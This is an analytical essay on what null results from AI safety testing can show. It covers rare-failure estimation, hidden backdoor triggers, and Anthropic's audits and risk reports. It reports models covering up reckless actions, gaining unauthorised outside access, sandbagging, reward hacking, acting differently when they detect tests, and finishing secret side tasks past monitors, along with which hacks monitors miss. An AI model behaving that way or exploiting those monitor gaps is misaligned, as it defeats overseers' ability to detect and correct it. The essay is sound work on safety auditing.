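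Dependence also matters when an AI agent can keep trying, because the agent may keep its progress after a failure. Developers sometimes divide a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources, into milestones and test the agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what can be claimed when an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

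Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Suppose that on 1% of occasions the agent chooses an approach that works at every milestone. Tests of single milestones would show a success rate of 1%, and an auditor who assumed independence would put the chance of passing two milestones in two attempts at 0.01%, when it is actually 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test can't show whether the states an agent reaches in use are as difficult as the prepared ones.

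Attackers choose their prompts deliberately. If one prompt in 100,000 makes the model disclose account details, a test of 3,000 random prompts has a 97% chance of finding nothing, while an attacker who knows the prompt succeeds every time. A bound on the failure rate for random prompts can therefore be correct without limiting how often the attacker succeeds. The extreme case is a trigger that random prompts almost never contain.

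Auditors can respond by choosing prompts that are likely to cause failures. A clean result then no longer bounds the failure rate in ordinary use, but it may be stronger evidence that the model is safe. Kaur gives an invented example in which an attack works on an unsafe model 90% of the time and on a safe one 10% of the time. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the unsafe model responded harmfully to 0.1% of random prompts and the safe one to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. If an attack works equally often on safe and unsafe models, its failure is not evidence of safety.

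### Failures too rare to sample

By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is at most one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes this calculation for ordinary software, and considers proving that most inputs are safe so that only the rest need sampling. If a proof covers 99.9% of inputs, about three million clean tests on the remaining 0.1% are enough. Nobody can prove this much about a large language model, so researchers instead make failures more frequent in the test and then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for this.

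Rare failures matter even on a single prompt, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random, 74.0% got at least one harmful answer.

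To estimate such probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They changed the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled *k* answers from the altered model, and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely it was under the original:

estimated probability = (1/k) × the sum, over harmful answers, of (probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

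If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This weighting matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check with 10,000 ordinary samples.

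If the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer that the original would give, the method's estimate will usually be too low, but occasionally far too high when one of those answers turns up. The method also needs access to the weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. It pauses many answers partway through, copies those that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the others, and reweights the answers so that the estimate stays correct on average. On three categories of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B, the best version was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of samples.

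These errors are for averages over five runs, and the harmful answers weren't very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. In a test with a small story-writing model, the true probability was about one in 80,000. One version's average over 40 runs was off by only 1%, but its standard deviation from run to run was larger than the true probability. An auditor who ran it once could easily get an estimate several times too high or too low.

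Researchers have checked estimates for much rarer events, but mostly on small models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights instead of its activations to make the event more likely. They tested this on more than 300 events with independently known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates on GPT-2 were within about a factor of 16 of the truth on average. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show which side of a limit a rate falls on when the two are close.

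Developers also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be once many more people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of 100 to 1,000 test prompts was to produce a specific harmful answer. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and used it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They drew both sets of prompts from the same source, so they didn't test how well the forecasts hold up when users change their behaviour or attackers learn from failed attempts.

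For a hidden trigger, the important question is how often a random input produces a particular output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied this in models with one to four layers, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Other researchers had already measured these probabilities by running about four billion random inputs, but the lowest ones are based on about four occurrences each.

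Parulekar and Liu's own method works with activations instead of text. It estimates the probability in stages, each requiring activations closer to producing the output, and multiplies the results. Six stages with a 10% chance each give one in a million. The method was less biased than an older one that tended to overestimate, but its errors varied more from one output to another. It can also arrive at activations that no real text would produce, and Parulekar and Liu say its estimates are not certified bounds.

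The methods that searched for text directly often found no input that produced the rarest outputs, so they estimated those outputs' probability as zero. Because these methods didn't draw their inputs at random, the rule of three can't give an upper bound on that probability.

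## How do AI developers use and word findings of "no anomaly"?

AI developers look for hidden harmful behaviour in a model before releasing it, and report what they find. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model. Since February 2026 it has also published risk reports, which cover all its models and the safeguards around them. Most of the evidence comes from simulated scenarios and from monitoring real use, and little comes from anomaly detection in the narrow sense. But when these methods find nothing, the same questions arise as when an anomaly detector flags nothing.

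### Ruling out a goal, but not a backdoor

The first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A model with coherent misaligned goals would pursue them in many situations and try to hide them. A model with context-dependent misalignment would misbehave only in a narrow set of situations, as a backdoored model does.

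Anthropic makes three claims to argue that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent goals: its training was unlikely to produce them, a broad assessment found no evidence of them, and the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from such an assessment. In terms of Bayes' rule, these claims concern the prior probability of such goals, the lack of evidence for them, and the probability that the assessment would detect them if they existed. Anthropic says that no single claim is sufficient, but that together they make the chance of such goals "very low".

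The conclusion about context-dependent misalignment is much weaker. Anthropic knows of no way to fully rule out new misbehaviour in untested scenarios, and it expects backdoors to be "especially difficult to catch". It therefore assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare patterns of misbehaviour that nobody has discovered, and relies on monitoring and security to limit the harm. Citing the report as evidence that the model has no backdoor is a misreading.

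Anthropic is similarly specific about its interpretability work, in which researchers spent several person-weeks examining the model's internals. The company thinks this work would probably have caught coherent goals that were active in many contexts, but probably not misalignment that was inactive in the contexts studied. Readers can therefore see which hypotheses the null result counts against, though "probably" is Anthropic's judgement and not a measured rate.

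The wording is less careful elsewhere. In one test, researchers told the model to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main task. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concludes that a model with similar skill and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". That is too strong for a single attempt, because 18% isn't negligible and the model may have botched the side task unnoticed in some of the failures. The conclusion is more plausible for a model that tries many times. Anthropic adds that the test doesn't provide strong evidence.

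Anthropic discarded the results of another test, which was meant to show whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. Anthropic judged that the test hadn't drawn out what the model could do.

### What did the audits miss?

Anthropic has tested its auditing methods on models that it deliberately made to misbehave, which researchers call model organisms. The February report describes the exercises in the first four rows of the table. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model available only to selected customers.

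| Planted misbehaviour | Who looked for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden objective, with training to resist discovery | Teams of human investigators | Found by 3 of 4 teams |
| Quirks that the model's instructions told it to show | Automated audit alone | 7 of 10 found |
| Subtle misalignment from realistic training | Automated audit and brief human review | 4 of 4 found |
| Open sabotage of Anthropic | A human with an auditing agent | 3 of 3 found |
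| Flawed code, but only after several sessions with the same memory file | Alignment audit | Missed |

If the automated audit's true detection rate is 70% and false alarms are rare, a clean result divides the odds of a similar quirk by about three. But seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Even four out of four are compatible with a rate as low as 47%.

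What an audit finds also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. One of the three quirks the audit missed was a passive form of sandbagging on research, which is easy to confuse with ordinary weakness. Anthropic says this miss is relevant to the risks in its report. The auditors did find the open saboteurs, but those models had no training to conceal what they were doing. The first exercise was the only one in which Anthropic worked hard to make the misbehaviour difficult to discover.

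In February, Anthropic fairly concluded that its methods catch "at least the large majority" of the behaviours studied in its auditing exercises, at least in weaker models. It expected its current audits to be "strictly and substantially more effective" than those in the exercises, but it hadn't fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or its most capable models. It acknowledges that those models are also the most likely to be able to evade detection.

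The audit missed the model in the last row, which behaved normally until it had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic considers this consistent with its view that an audit may not detect behaviour that occurs rarely or never in the situations it covers. That is reasonable, but predicting a miss doesn't make the audit better at finding such behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use detected the flawed code, and its monitoring of training detected the data used to plant the behaviour. This is good evidence that the methods miss different things. However, monitoring a model in use can only detect misbehaviour after it has started.

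In the same passage, Anthropic writes that auditing detected misaligned models in all its earlier exercises, but the footnote to that sentence gives the figure of 7 out of 10. The sentence is true only in the sense that the auditors caught something in every exercise, and a reader who skipped the footnote would probably think they had caught everything.

Anthropic also tested a key part of its training monitor on reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of them. It did not reliably catch some hacks in which the model completed only the part of the task that would be graded, or one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that another model accepted it. For these kinds of hack, the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that no hack occurred than the 90% figure suggests.

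### Problems that came to light later

Evaluations have also missed behaviour that nobody had planted. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to cover them up. Anthropic writes that it wasn't aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. Its evaluations hadn't revealed the most concerning behaviour, which it noticed only when staff used the model for complex work.

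A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out the relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it came across transcripts that the search had left out, which contained a fourth incident.

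Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". This wording is well chosen because it leaves open whether there were milder cases.

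Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but limited check on the search. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, so they may have left similar traces. An incident that left none of the signs the first scan searched for would never have reached the second. Anthropic could learn more by hiding a few hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

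Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA*, a French news report on Anthropic's second risk report, describes another case, in which filters for biological weapons content were inactive for eleven months on platforms used by outside contractors. The same setting disabled the alert log, so the lack of alerts from some 133 million exchanges gave no evidence about whether misuse had occurred. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the exchanges and had people review a small part of what it flagged. The reviewers found no clearly concerning misuse, apart from a handful of conversations with possible dual uses.

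Anthropic concluded that other, undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely, and raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the cybersecurity incidents had increased the company's uncertainty. Neither review found an impending catastrophe, but the changes make sense because a developer's earlier null results become weaker evidence when it learns that its checks miss more than it thought.

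### Did the Opus 4.8 card claim too much?

A critic can accept a developer's conclusion and still doubt how the developer reached it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down. A published critique of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, takes a similar position. It argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

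One objection is that reading a model's written reasoning can miss a lot. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the task. A tool that interprets activations found signs of exploiting the grader in about 0.5% of the episodes sampled. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing, since Anthropic considers some of the cases in the 0.5% benign. If they did, someone who read only the written reasoning would catch about one case in five. The gap is still a good reason not to infer much from clean written reasoning. It also counts in the card's favour, since it is visible only because Anthropic used both methods and published both results.

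The critic also doubts that the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it became somewhat more willing to help with misuse and to deceive people unprompted. Some of its good behaviour may therefore depend on recognising a test. The evidence isn't clear, because suppressing a meaningless pattern of activations reduced the model's mentions of being tested about as much. But if the intervention doesn't work as intended, it can't provide much reassurance either. In April, Anthropic had already admitted that it had no direct evidence that this method would reliably reveal misalignment hidden during tests.

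Anthropic now says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

The strongest objection is that the models used as judges may share blind spots with Opus 4.8, and running more sessions would not reveal them. Opus 4.7, the predecessor of Opus 4.8, screened the training transcripts and scored some of the evaluations. A variant of Opus 4.7 also took part in the automated audit of about 2,600 sessions, alongside Mythos Preview. Anthropic checked whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, but a judge without that bias can still make the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

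Anthropic also monitored early use, examined the model's internals and had two outside organisations test it. Using several methods is a good answer to the first objection, where one method found what another missed. It is a weaker answer to the last objection, because the outside tests covered fewer scenarios and Claude models did much of the judging elsewhere. The critique shows that there was less independent evidence than the number of methods suggests, but it doesn't refute the rating of "very low", which also depends on the model's abilities and on safeguards.

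The same problem could affect Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which grades its claims more finely. It calls severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment "very unlikely" based on four arguments that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the arguments can justify the stronger claim if each can fail without the others. But the arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment both become weaker if models are better at hiding misalignment than Anthropic thinks, a possibility the report lists among its limitations.

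### "We see no indication"

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said of cyberattacks, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." It also said that the company had "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Both phrases are more accurate than saying that the capability or the jailbreak doesn't exist. They describe the result of a search, but not how likely the search was to find either one if it existed.

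Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports the best scores yet on the automated behavioural audit and adds that alignment testing "still has limits". It also mentions that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the model before release. METR's summary of that evaluation (2026) says that it looked at the model's effect on AI research and didn't attempt to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. The lack of alignment concerns in the summary is therefore no evidence about alignment, though a reader of the announcement could easily take METR's testing as outside support for the alignment results.

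METR staff examined the alignment argument in Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Such a review can find gaps in an argument but not misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests missed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

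### A claim that the evidence supports

Anthropic's documents contain much of the information needed to interpret a null result, but often many pages away from the result. A fuller statement about Opus 4.6 would be that the assessment found no coherent misaligned goals, that an earlier version of the automated audit detected 7 of 10 quirks planted in a weaker model, and that the assessment would probably miss a backdoor. The statement couldn't include a numerical bound on the chance of a hidden goal, because nobody has a random sample of models with such goals.

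For a specific pattern, an auditor can provide a bound. The auditor who wrote, "The model is robust to the trigger phrase," could defend only the statement that the detector had flagged nothing. Suppose the model answers letters for a bank, and the auditor plants a similar backdoor in a copy and runs a new test. The report could then read:

> We tested whether the phrase makes the model disclose account details. We inserted it into 3,000 letters, drawn at random from the English letters the bank received in June, and ran a Mahalanobis detector with a false alarm rate of 1%. It flagged 31 letters. We read the model's replies to them, and none disclosed account details. In a copy of the model that we had trained to disclose details in response to the phrase, the detector flagged 160 of 200 letters that led to a disclosure. If the detector works equally well on the bank's model, then with 95%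 confidence, at most 0.13% of June's English letters would lead to a disclosure with the phrase inserted. We did not test letters in other languages, variants of the phrase, combinations with other phrases, or letters written to evade the detector.

The bound depends on the assumption that the detector works equally well on the bank's model. Allowing for the small number of planted cases would raise the bound only to about 0.14%, but if an unplanted backdoor affects the activations differently, the true rate could be far higher. The auditor could avoid this assumption by reading all 3,000 replies instead of relying on the detector. If none disclosed account details, the bound would fall to 0.1%.
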